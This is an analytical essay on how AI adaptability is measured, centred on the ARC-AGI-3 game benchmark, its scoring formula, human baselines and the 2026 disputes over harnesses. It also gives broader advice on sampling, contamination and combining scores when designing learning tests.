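According to the ARC Prize Foundation, people take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. AI systems did badly on them for years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models went from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 percent within a $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation (quoted in Willison 2024). o3 had trained on the public puzzles.

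ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses puzzles that combine several rules, and people need about five minutes for each. The explainer *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* discusses why only two to five people in nine found the intended solution. By December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle, and 54 percent for a system Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 a puzzle.

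The Foundation suspected that models had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, so for the third version it changed the format and hid most of the tasks.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Each uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. A model is told in its prompt that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what the controls do or what counts as winning.

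The designers say the games test four abilities: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In an imaginary maze, a player explores by pressing a key and seeing a square move. The player then models the game by predicting that the square will stop at walls, and sets a goal by guessing that reaching an oddly coloured cell will end the level. Finally, the player plans and follows a route, changing it when a guard gets in the way.

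Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, while later ones combine what the player has learned. Luck is little help after the first level, because the designers required that random play solve each of these levels at most once in 10,000 tries.

The Foundation has published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, whose providers agree not to keep the data. The remaining 55 are for its annual contest, and very few people have access to them.

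The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but its testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent officially, which is consistent with the paper. Either way, public and official scores aren't directly comparable.

### How the score works

For each level a system completes, the score is:

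level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline, the number of actions a typical successful player needed, and a is the number the system took. In ARC Prize's example, a level has a baseline of 10 actions, so a system that takes 10 scores 100 percent, one that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Thinking and using tools don't count as actions.

A level's score can go up to 115 percent, so a system gets a little credit for beating the baseline. The technical paper gives this limit in its text, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132 percent.

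Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last and add up to 15. Suppose a system matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and fails level 5. Its score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15, or about 32 percent. Even with perfect efficiency on the first four levels, it could not have scored more than 67 percent.

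The game's total is capped at 100 percent, but extra credit on some levels can make up for poor play on another, so a perfect total doesn't necessarily mean that the system matched people on every level. For example, a system that took twice the baseline on level 1 and earned 115 percent on the other four would still get a perfect score.

To save money, the Foundation stops a run when a system has used five times the baseline on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn only 4 percent. But a system stopped on level 2 never reaches the later levels, which carry most of the weight, and it might have played those more efficiently.

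### What the human baseline represents

The Foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions. According to the technical paper, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants saw each game only once and earned $5 for each one they solved, on top of a fee of at least $115. Successful attempts took about eight minutes. A game could be included only if at least two people completed every level.

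The launch announcement says that humans score 100 percent, in the sense that at least some people can solve each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42 percent) were complete solutions. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of twelve solved another. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester would score 48 percent.

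The forum user momom2 objects that the Foundation takes its baseline only from people who succeeded. The game that only two of twelve people solved is an extreme case. When an even number of people finish a level, the Foundation uses the slower of the middle two, so the slower of those two players sets the baseline for the game's last level, and the other ten have no effect on it.

This makes the baseline a reasonable standard for competent first-time play, but 100 percent is well above what an average person would score. The user momom2 also complains that the scoring heavily penalises play below human level and hides most differences above it, so it is close to a simple test of whether a system matches people. That criticism is overstated for systems in the middle, since scores of 25 and 60 percent do reflect different performances. At the top, though, the score can't distinguish a system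 that slightly beats people from one that needs a tenth as many actions.

The original baseline, set by the second-best of ten first-time players, was stricter. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the best result, and a player who did very well on every level but one would score below 100. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the Foundation switched to the median successful player on 14 April 2026 and raised the cap for a level from 100 to 115 percent. The Foundation estimated the net effect at about half a percentage point.

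The Foundation appears to have recalculated the launch scores. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 0.26 percent for frontier AI, while the April version of the technical paper lists 0.50 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20 for GPT-5.4 and 0.10 for Grok 4.20. The change is too small to explain the later rise in scores.

### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

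Progress was slow at first. The Foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and both models scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Karten (2026) noted in *Continual Harness* that the best verified score at the end of June was 1.5 percent. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
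|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

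The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing a long conversation. The December scores come from results that the Foundation released on 4 December and Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

Part of the steep rise comes from the scoring, which squares the ratio of the baseline number of actions to the number a system takes. A system that completes every level with three times the baseline number of actions scores 11 percent, and halving its actions would raise the score to 44 percent. But squaring can't explain a rise from almost zero to almost the maximum, because the models in March could hardly complete the games at all.

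ARC Prize also found that, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about 52 percent fewer on average. Once a leading model had figured out how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person or better. Before launch, the Foundation had expected that AI systems might solve a game but need far more exploration than people.

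The 99.9 percent run was much less efficient with money, costing $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The score counts only actions, so it leaves out this difference, though computing costs and testers' fees aren't the same kind of cost.

### Astra's notes and solvers

In the standard harness, a model chooses which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. GPT-6 Astra developed a compact notation for these notes. In one game with adjustable coloured parts, it recorded the length of each part and wrote plans listing, in order, which parts to extend or shorten and by how much. It also matched each operation to the coordinates of the button that performed it. In another game, it used a single line to record the turn number, the player's position, the direction the player was facing and whether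 the player was carrying anything.

The Foundation also tested Astra in an outside harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. One game was a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added one with rules for combat and another that modelled the patrols. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened in the game. In longer runs, the model built small software libraries for a single game.

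A note of where everything is, or a plan for a single position, isn't a heuristic. But to write useful notes, the model must first decide which features of the game matter, and that decision also helps on later levels. The maze programs go further by turning guesses about the rules into a way of choosing actions. If those guesses are right, searching the possible moves can guarantee a solution, which a heuristic does not.

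The levels also give a tester the second case needed to rule out luck. Later levels reuse and combine earlier ideas, so a system that had stumbled on a solution would soon get stuck. Astra completed nearly everything with few actions and without being told the rules, which is good evidence that it produced effective guidance for games that were new to it.

The evidence is weaker on range. Astra wrote its solvers for particular games, and the Foundation reports no case of a solver from one game helping in another. The general method of modelling a game and then planning with the model did carry over, but Astra may have learned it from the vast amount of programming in its training. If so, Astra resembles an ensemble that builds narrow methods as needed, which can still be very adaptable.

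The notation is better evidence about Astra itself than the solvers are, because Astra had no code interpreter in the standard harness. People gave it one in PRO-LONG, while the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. The Foundation therefore treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### OpenAI's complaint about the harness

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July led to a public dispute about how to test models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI examined the runs and found two problems with the official harness.

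The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which removed the model's early observations.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that it trains and sells its models with these settings, so a test without them measures a setup that nobody uses.

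The comparison with people supports OpenAI, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and a person who forgot it after every move would probably play badly too. OpenAI's comparison with Claude Opus 5 is less convincing. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* sets the 38.3 percent against 30.2 percent for Opus 5, but OpenAI's figure is for the public games and Opus 5's is an official score.

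Later results suggest that keeping private reasoning is only part of the explanation. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 percent in the standard harness, twice its score at low effort. The model may have been writing its reasoning in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. With the adapter, it scored 96.7 percent at the same setting. If the model had little or no private reasoning to preserve, most of that gain must have come from how the adapter handles a long history.

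### The case for a neutral interface

The Foundation wanted a single simple interface so that differences in scores would reflect differences between models. It also argued that a future AGI shouldn't need people to build special software before it can approach a new task, and the human testers had started with no preparation.

The ARC Prize Foundation had evidence that special software built around a model, called a harness, could give a misleading impression of the model's ability. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0 with or without the harness, because the harness contained a strategy that happened to suit only some games.

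The Foundation also released a harness that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying human players' moves. The harness has no intelligence, which is a good reason to be careful with any score on the public set.

In his response to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer could use, even if they differed between companies, provided that testers reported the settings and the cost. By September, the Foundation was publishing and labelling both results.

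The standard harness measures how well a model learns when it must choose and write its own notes, and the adapter measures how well it learns with the memory its developer provides. Customers will usually care more about the adapter score. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models because its scores still separate them, while the three reported adapter scores are all between 97.5 and 100 percent.

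### The model or the system around it

Outside groups have raised scores much further without changing the models. NVIDIA (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 inside its agent system, AVO, and the score rose from 30 to 100 percent. Zeng and colleagues' harness similarly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the Foundation's 2026 best-paper prize for a system that records everything a model has seen and done, and lets the model search that record with code.

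Every test measures a model together with some harness, but harnesses differ in what they contribute. Keeping a model's earlier thoughts gives it no information about any game. A harness like Zeng and colleagues', which tells the model how to work out a game, provides a useful general strategy. A harness that includes tricks for particular games gives the model part of the answer to those games.

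The builders deserve the credit for any such strategy, but the finished system may still be highly adaptable. NVIDIA describes AVO as a general-purpose system for long tasks, and running the same software on tasks unrelated to the games would test this. If the software helps there too, it has added to the system's generality. The Duke harness failed a much easier version of that test, since its benefit didn't extend to all the games in the same benchmark.

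The boundary also moves, because the next model may do by itself what people supply as a strategy today. The Foundation expects the best ideas from outside harnesses to end up inside commercial models. It gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Researchers first added this to GPT-3 from outside, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

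### What a high score shows

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence of adaptability in a limited setting if it comes from a general model that nobody prepared for the test. GPT-6 Astra had to discover the controls, rules and goal of each game, and it did so in fewer actions than most successful people needed. Having already learned many skills would not be enough, unless they included playing these games or very similar ones.

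The same score is much weaker evidence of adaptability if the system was built for the benchmark. In the 2026 contest, four teams passed 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent, up from the previous winner's 24 percent. Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards and trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the contest's public leaderboard.

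Some systems use no neural networks. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program that searches for short rules to explain each puzzle. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computer time on each. The same approach can also recover equations from measurements in physics and biology, though it is clearly not a general intelligence.

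Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard harness, though on a different hidden set. ARC Prize (2026) describes an earlier entry from the same team, a small open model that played the games by writing and running Python. A contest system and a leading commercial model can therefore get similar scores even if only one of them can draft a contract or prove a theorem.

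The Foundation tries to address this by restricting its official leaderboard to widely used models. A commercial provider must earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that its customers will push it to make models that are useful for many things. This makes it less likely that a model on the leaderboard can only play these games. But a large company could still also train its model on thousands of similar games, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

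The games are also simple compared with most of life. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Nothing changes until the player acts, the controls are few, and each game ends at a definite goal. People solve them in minutes, so they don't test whether a system can learn a job over several months or remember it afterwards. Someone learning to manage a shop has to deal with customers who change their minds, and may not find out for weeks whether a decision was good.

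In March, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Scores improved rapidly within six months. The Foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation and a "step-function change" in ability, but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

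That position is consistent with its definition of AGI, because ARC-AGI-3 covers only a small sample of the skills that people can learn. However, the result counts against the Foundation's April 2026 claim that reasoning models were tied to fields they already knew well and could adapt to new ones only to a limited extent. Defending that claim would require showing that Astra's training had covered games much like those in ARC-AGI-3.

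The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. In September, the Foundation said it was also considering how to test whether a system can improve itself. Invention and self-improvement are both harder to score than a game. A program can detect when a player has won and count the moves, but judging an invention means deciding whether the idea is new and how valuable it is.

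## Building a graded test of adaptability

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 from small grid games, kept most of them private, counted the actions each model took and compared the results with people's. Other teams that tested learning in 2026 made different choices at nearly every step, and some of those choices changed which model scored best.

### Drawing tasks from a scope

A score on a hundred tasks is evidence about a wider range of tasks only if the hundred represent that range. A tester who picks the tasks first and then looks for a range to match them will tend to claim too much. Defining the range first and then sampling tasks from it by a stated rule is safer.

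Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, define their scope as all the games that people could design and other people would enjoy. They weight each game by how likely people are to create and spread it. They argue that games are small-scale versions of real activities, so the full range of games covers the abilities people need in life. This scope gives hardly any weight to environments that nobody would want to enter, unlike a scope of all computable environments.

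Nobody can list every possible game, so the researchers started from existing ones. They took the top 100 games in each of five App Store categories in 15 countries, 7,500 entries in all, and added 500 independent games from the Steam store. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used a language model to select games that a person could play within a few minutes, that a program could score, and that required little specialised knowledge. This left a hundred games. Another model rewrote each in a standard form, while people tested and corrected the results.

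Every filter makes the sample less representative of all the games people play. The filters exclude poker, because it takes specialised knowledge, and any game that takes a week to learn. Ying and colleagues accept that their first hundred games are mostly casual, so for now their results apply only to casual games.

A graded test also needs both easy and hard tasks. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) invented 70 text games for *DiG-bench* and sorted them into seven tiers by how hard models found them. Of the models they tested on all 70 games, the weakest won one game and the strongest, Claude Opus 5, won 50. If all the games had come from the top tier, many of the models might have tied near zero.

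### XLand and the Adaptive Agent

DeepMind had earlier used a program to generate enormous numbers of tasks in XLand, a simulated 3D world. Each task combines a landscape, a set of objects, a goal for each player and sometimes other players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how the researchers chose test tasks from these. Random draws could have missed whole kinds of game, so they grouped games by how far the players' goals conflicted and how evenly balanced the sides were, and drew equal numbers from each group. They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek, and kept them out of training.

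Two years later, DeepMind used a new version of XLand to measure learning. Each task now had its own rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube might replace them. The tester could hide these rules, so the player had to discover them by experiment. The new version had more than 10^40 possible tasks.

The Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent, AdA, on a pool of 25 billion of these tasks and tested it on 1,000 others. Each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds, then the task restarted, but AdA kept its memory of earlier trials. The team did not retrain the network during the test, so any improvement had to come from what AdA remembered.

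The team gave AdA between 1 and 13 trials at a task and recorded its score on the last one. The score with a single trial measured what AdA could do without practice, and the increase with more trials measured how well it adapted. AdA improved on more than 80 percent of the test tasks. On 30 handmade tasks it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

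A generator can supply endless tasks and still rarely produce some kinds. One handmade task required the player to use one object as a tool to move another, which XLand's generated tasks hardly ever require. AdA failed this task, though people could do it. AdA was therefore a fast learner within the kinds of task its generator often made, and the thousand generated test tasks could not have revealed this limit.

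### Keeping the tasks new

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling answers. Contamination can happen without cheating, because people copy test questions onto websites and developers train models on text from the web.

Testers usually respond by hiding the tasks, but a model can still learn the format. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call the result knowledge-dependent overfitting. A hidden set exposes ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples and does badly on anything else. But a reasoning model that has trained on many public puzzles can do well on hidden ones that closely resemble them. It may have learned what sorts of rule to expect and which methods tend to work.

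Chollet and colleagues inferred this mainly from the colour names in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning, but could not tell how much it raised scores. A tester could roughly estimate the effect by presenting the same hidden puzzles in an unfamiliar notation. If a model's score fell much further than people's, it had probably been relying on the format, although the new notation might also be harder for it to read.

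Practising a format can also teach more general skills. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 22 puzzle games in which the player draws a path across a grid without knowing which paths are allowed. Its score on 17 private games with different rules rose from 2.1 to 5.4 out of 100. It also gained an average of 4.1 points on four outside tests of rule-finding, with the clearest gains in breaking invented ciphers and choosing informative experiments.

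Some of what the model learned was useful beyond the puzzles, but the score on the private games alone could not have shown this. A tester who wants to know whether training has made a system more adaptable needs a second test in a different format.

Tests also differ in how new the hidden tasks are. Ning and colleagues tested a model on some games that combined familiar rules in new ways and others whose rules were absent from training. Before training, the model scored near zero on the games with new rules. Reporting the two groups separately shows whether a system can only recombine what it has practised.

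Generated tasks are easy to produce, so a tester can replace them when they leak. Newly invented games take more work, but they can avoid the patterns that recur in a generator's tasks. In one game by Battleday and colleagues, for example, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. The group keeps 49 of its 70 games private.

Test designers can also choose rules that make prior knowledge misleading. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules. In one, set in an office, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. A model that relies on what it learned about offices in training will do badly until it adjusts to the results of its actions.

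Adapted versions of popular games, by contrast, are a better sample of what people play, but models have probably read about many of them. Ying and colleagues keep 90 percent of their games private, which protects the new code and levels but doesn't make well-known types of game unfamiliar to the models.

### How much practice to allow

Ying and colleagues gave each person 120 seconds with a game, while Li and colleagues gave each model five complete attempts at most games and ten at the hardest. Both limits are reasonable, but they favour different learners.

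The length of a test can change which model scores higher. Over the first five levels of each game in *Witness*, Claude Fable 5 scored 36.4 and GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 29.8. Over all twenty levels, Astra Pro scored 12.8 and Fable 5 scored 8.3. The early levels introduce the rules, while the later ones mostly require planning with rules the player already knows, so the longer test gives more weight to using knowledge and less to acquiring it.

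Test designers disagree about whether to penalise exploration. Battleday and colleagues limit the number of steps but don't deduct marks for using them, because a good experiment often leads away from the goal. Many of their games include a separate area where the player can try things out. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, gives lower scores to players who use more actions.

If a test doesn't count actions, blind search can look like learning. When the ARC Prize Foundation tried out its first few games in 2025, random search could easily solve some of them. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the winning contest entry learned which actions changed the screen and tried those more often, using 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels.

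A tester can satisfy both sides by scoring success and reporting the number of actions beside it. Separating actions that explore the rules from actions that carry out a plan also helps, as ARC Prize suggests, although an observer can't always tell them apart. Only the first run at a game measures how a person or machine learns it. After enough practice, some players in the preview found the shortest possible solutions, which showed how well they remembered the game.

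### Reading a learning curve

Suppose two agents each make four attempts at the same task. Li and colleagues' measures describe them like this:

| Measure | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Best score | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Gain (last two attempts minus first two) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Slope of the best-fitting line, per attempt | 0 | 0.28 |

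D has the higher average, but E's improvement is the evidence of adaptability, because E started with almost nothing that worked and was doing well by the third attempt.

D's scores don't show how adaptable it is. It may have known the task beforehand, or it may have a fixed routine that scores 0.8 and can never score higher. It may also have worked out the rules partway through its first attempt, in which case it learned faster than E. To find out, the tester could look at D's moves during that attempt and then change the hidden rule. If D explores briefly and scores 0.8 again, it is probably a fast learner. If it repeats its old moves and fails, it was probably relying on a stored solution.

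Real models show a milder version of the same contrast. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, at 61.0. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 51.1 but gained 25.2 points, compared with 23.0 for Claude.

That difference in gain is too small to rank the two models confidently. As a control, Li and colleagues also ran an older model, Claude Opus 5, and erased its memory after every attempt. It could carry nothing forward, so its gain should have been about zero, but the gain was −5.1. Evidently, either chance or differences between the attempts can move the measure by several points.

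Scores can also rise across attempts because a system memorises moves. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing identical games with games that kept the same rules but changed the characters or layout between attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt on the identical games, the fastest of seven models in the same harness, but by only 2.2 when the details changed. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 points per attempt on the identical games and 3.5 on the changed ones. Some of the weaker systems repeated choices such as a position on a menu, even after the menu changed. Opus 5's improvement is better evidence of a learned heuristic than Sonnet 5's, because more of it carried over when the details changed.

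Low scores also need careful interpretation, because a player can fail to find the rules or fail to use them. Ning and colleagues separated these two failures by giving models a written statement of the rules. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 59.9 to 97.8 with the rules, but only to 63.6 with general advice of the same length. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose only from 8.0 to 10.1, so it would have done badly even if it hadn't had to discover the rules. In Battleday and colleagues' games, providing the rules raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's wins from 18 to 69 out of 70.

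Reading the screen can be another obstacle. Battleday and colleagues translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people took. On the original test, it had scored under 1 percent. Their harness also preserved the model's private reasoning, so the translation may not explain the whole difference.

Testers can examine the quality of a player's experiments as well as their results. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) uses a game of guessing hidden rules and measures how much each trial is expected to reduce uncertainty about them. Suppose eight rules are equally likely. A trial certain to eliminate four of them yields one bit of information, and a trial that would turn out the same under all eight yields none. This measure can show that a player is learning efficiently before it wins anything, but it requires a list of possible rules and their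 probabilities, which few real tasks have.

### Choosing what to compare scores with

Raw scores from different tasks are rarely comparable. A player might earn 40 points in one game and 9,000 in another, so testers usually divide each score by some reference value.

The reference is often human performance, which studies define differently. Ying and colleagues use the median of people they recruited online. Li and colleagues had between 21 and 30 students play each game and highlight the best record in each. Those records had a higher peak than any AI system they tested, 84.3 against 81.8, but a lower average across attempts than Claude Opus 5.5. People are still ahead here when the comparison uses the best student's best attempt.

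For some puzzles, a computer can find the shortest solution. Claude Fable 5's score on the early *Witness* levels falls from 36.4 to 20.9 when that solution replaces human performance as the reference. The shortest solution doesn't depend on who took part, but it is an unfair target for a learner, because a first-time player needs extra moves to find out the rules.

A specialised system is another non-human baseline. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (May 2026) defines a system as adaptive over a stated range of tasks to the extent that it meets three conditions. It performs nearly as well as a system specialised for each task. People do not adjust its settings for each task. It changes its own parameters, structure or way of learning in response to what it infers about the task.

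The accompanying index is:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

- h is the average number of settings that people must choose to use the system on a task.
- h_max is the number they must choose for the specialised system.
- ρ is the system's performance as a share of the specialised system's.

If the specialised system needs 50 settings, a system that needs 5 and performs 90 percent as well scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A system that needs none and performs 95 percent as well scores 0.95.

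This measure works for tasks that people can't do, such as predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. It also counts a prompt or harness written for one task as human help, which seems right. Boris Kriuk, who wrote the book, accepts that the index is crude and that developers could improve their scores by fixing settings during training.

A more serious problem for measuring learning is that the index has no term for experience, so a system that needs a million attempts can score the same as one that needs ten. A look-up table with all the answers would score a perfect 1. The definition excludes the table because it does not reconfigure itself, but the index doesn't measure reconfiguration. A tester could fix both problems by calculating ρ after a fixed amount of practice on new tasks.

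Somebody also has to build the specialised system, and a new game won't have one. The Adaptive Agents Team solved this by giving a copy of AdA extra training on the test tasks and dividing AdA's scores by the copy's. A score of 0.7 meant that AdA performed 70 percent as well as the same agent could with far more practice. This method works well for measuring how quickly an agent approaches its own limit, but not for comparing agents with different limits.

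### Combining the scores

Suppose a human baseline of 1 on each of four tasks.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Tasks at human level | 3 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.925 | 0.8 |
| Mean with each score capped at 1 | 0.775 | 0.8 |
| Geometric mean | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Lowest score | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Neither agent would pass a test that required human-level performance on every task. A has the higher ordinary mean and reaches human level on more tasks, while B does better on every other measure. A is the better choice if a person can do the fourth task, and B is better if one agent has to handle whatever tasks come up.

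The cap reverses the order of the means because it removes the credit A gets for beating people. Ning and colleagues also limit how much credit a model can earn for solving a level in fewer moves than people. Without their limits, a few very quick solutions would make up for many failures. Claude Fable 5 would fall from first to fourth on the early levels, and GPT-6 Astra Pro would lead with a score of 224.

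Changing the baseline can also reverse the agents' ranking by ordinary mean. If the people who tried the fourth task had scored half as well, A's score there would be 0.2 and B's would be 1.6. B would then lead by 1.0 to 0.95, even though both agents had played the same. The geometric mean avoids this problem because changing a task's baseline multiplies every agent's mean by the same factor.

The geometric mean, like the coherence-based measure, is too sensitive to scores near zero. Ying and colleagues use it but raise any score below 1 percent of the human median to 1 percent. The best of the seven models they tested, all from 2025, got 8.5 percent overall. Each model scored below the floor on 30 to 40 percent of the games. If those scores were really zero, a floor of 0.1 percent would have reduced the best model's overall score to about 4 percent.

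*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, the XLand paper, ranks each agent's scores from worst to best and compares agents at every percentile up to the median, instead of using a single number. An average can hide failures on rare tasks, and the lowest score can't distinguish between agents if one task is impossible for all of them. If agent B has the better worst score and agent A has the better median, the Strong Pareto principle ranks neither above the other.

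All these figures are for a single level of practice, so A's 0.1 on the fourth task could be its permanent limit or the first point on a curve like E's.

### What to publish beside the score

The same harness can help greatly on one test and not at all on another. Prime Agent, which lets a model write and run code, raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.6 to 68.1 on the early *Witness* levels but gave it no improvement on the two hardest tiers of *DiG-bench*. When Ning and colleagues counted only the *Witness* levels where Opus 5 had produced the winning moves without code, its score fell from 68.1 to 4.4. Code therefore produced most of the solutions, which readers need to know before they credit the model with the higher score. The lower score doesn't measure what the model could have done without code.

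A useful report would therefore include:

- the scope, the sampling rule and what each filter removed
- who wrote the tasks and when, and whether developers could have trained on others in the same format
- the score on every attempt, with enough repeated runs to show how much is chance
- the practice allowed and the actions, time and money used
- what the harness supplied, and how the system reached its solutions
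- the raw scores, and who or what set the baseline
- results for each task, including the failures

If there is room for only one chart, it could plot the median and 20th-percentile scores against the number of attempts. The Adaptive Agents Team used both measures for AdA. The median shows how quickly the system learns a typical task, and the 20th percentile shows whether practice also helps on tasks that are hard for it.

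## Whether scores on new tasks predict performance elsewhere

A careful test can measure how quickly a system learns the games or puzzles in it. We can treat the result as a measure of adaptability only if we assume that the system would learn other things quickly too. Researchers can check this assumption, which may be false.

### What would count against a single ability

Suppose ten models practise twenty games with hidden rules, then spend a week learning to run a simulated warehouse. If adaptability is one quantity, the models that improved most at the games should also improve most at running the warehouse. The prediction is about improvement because a model that already knew a lot about warehouses could do well without learning anything.

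The idea would be in doubt if the two sets of gains were unrelated, or if they were related only because newer and larger models do better at everything. In the second case, a general-knowledge quiz might predict the warehouse results just as well, and measuring adaptability would add nothing.

An experiment on one model is better evidence than a correlation between models, because it changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. When Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on path-drawing puzzles, the model also improved slightly on four outside tests. This supports the idea of a shared ability, but the outside tests, like the puzzles, were about finding rules.

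Dhar and colleagues doubt that evaluators need to assume a hidden ability. They write the assumption as a short list of numbers for each model, plus a function for each task that turns those numbers into a score. In their thought experiment, an engineer tries to build a robot with enough "athletic intelligence" for handball, badminton and polo, and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. Three numbers, one per sport, would describe any robot's results perfectly but would be useless for predicting its results in a fourth sport. A hidden ability is worth assuming if a few numbers fitted to some tasks predict results on others.

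Dhar and colleagues also compared models' scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the reply they prefer. The ARC-AGI scores were only weakly related to these ratings, and they also poorly predicted performance on practical tasks such as picking out names from a text. These results are a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC-AGI score. They are weaker evidence against treating general intelligence as adaptability, since people may vote for a reply because it is friendly, and picking out names takes little learning.

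### A common factor among AI models

The single component in Krakauer's study accounted for 90 percent of the variation among AI models, far more than g does among people. But successive releases and shared training text inflate that figure, and the 19 models may amount to far fewer independent cases than 19 people would.

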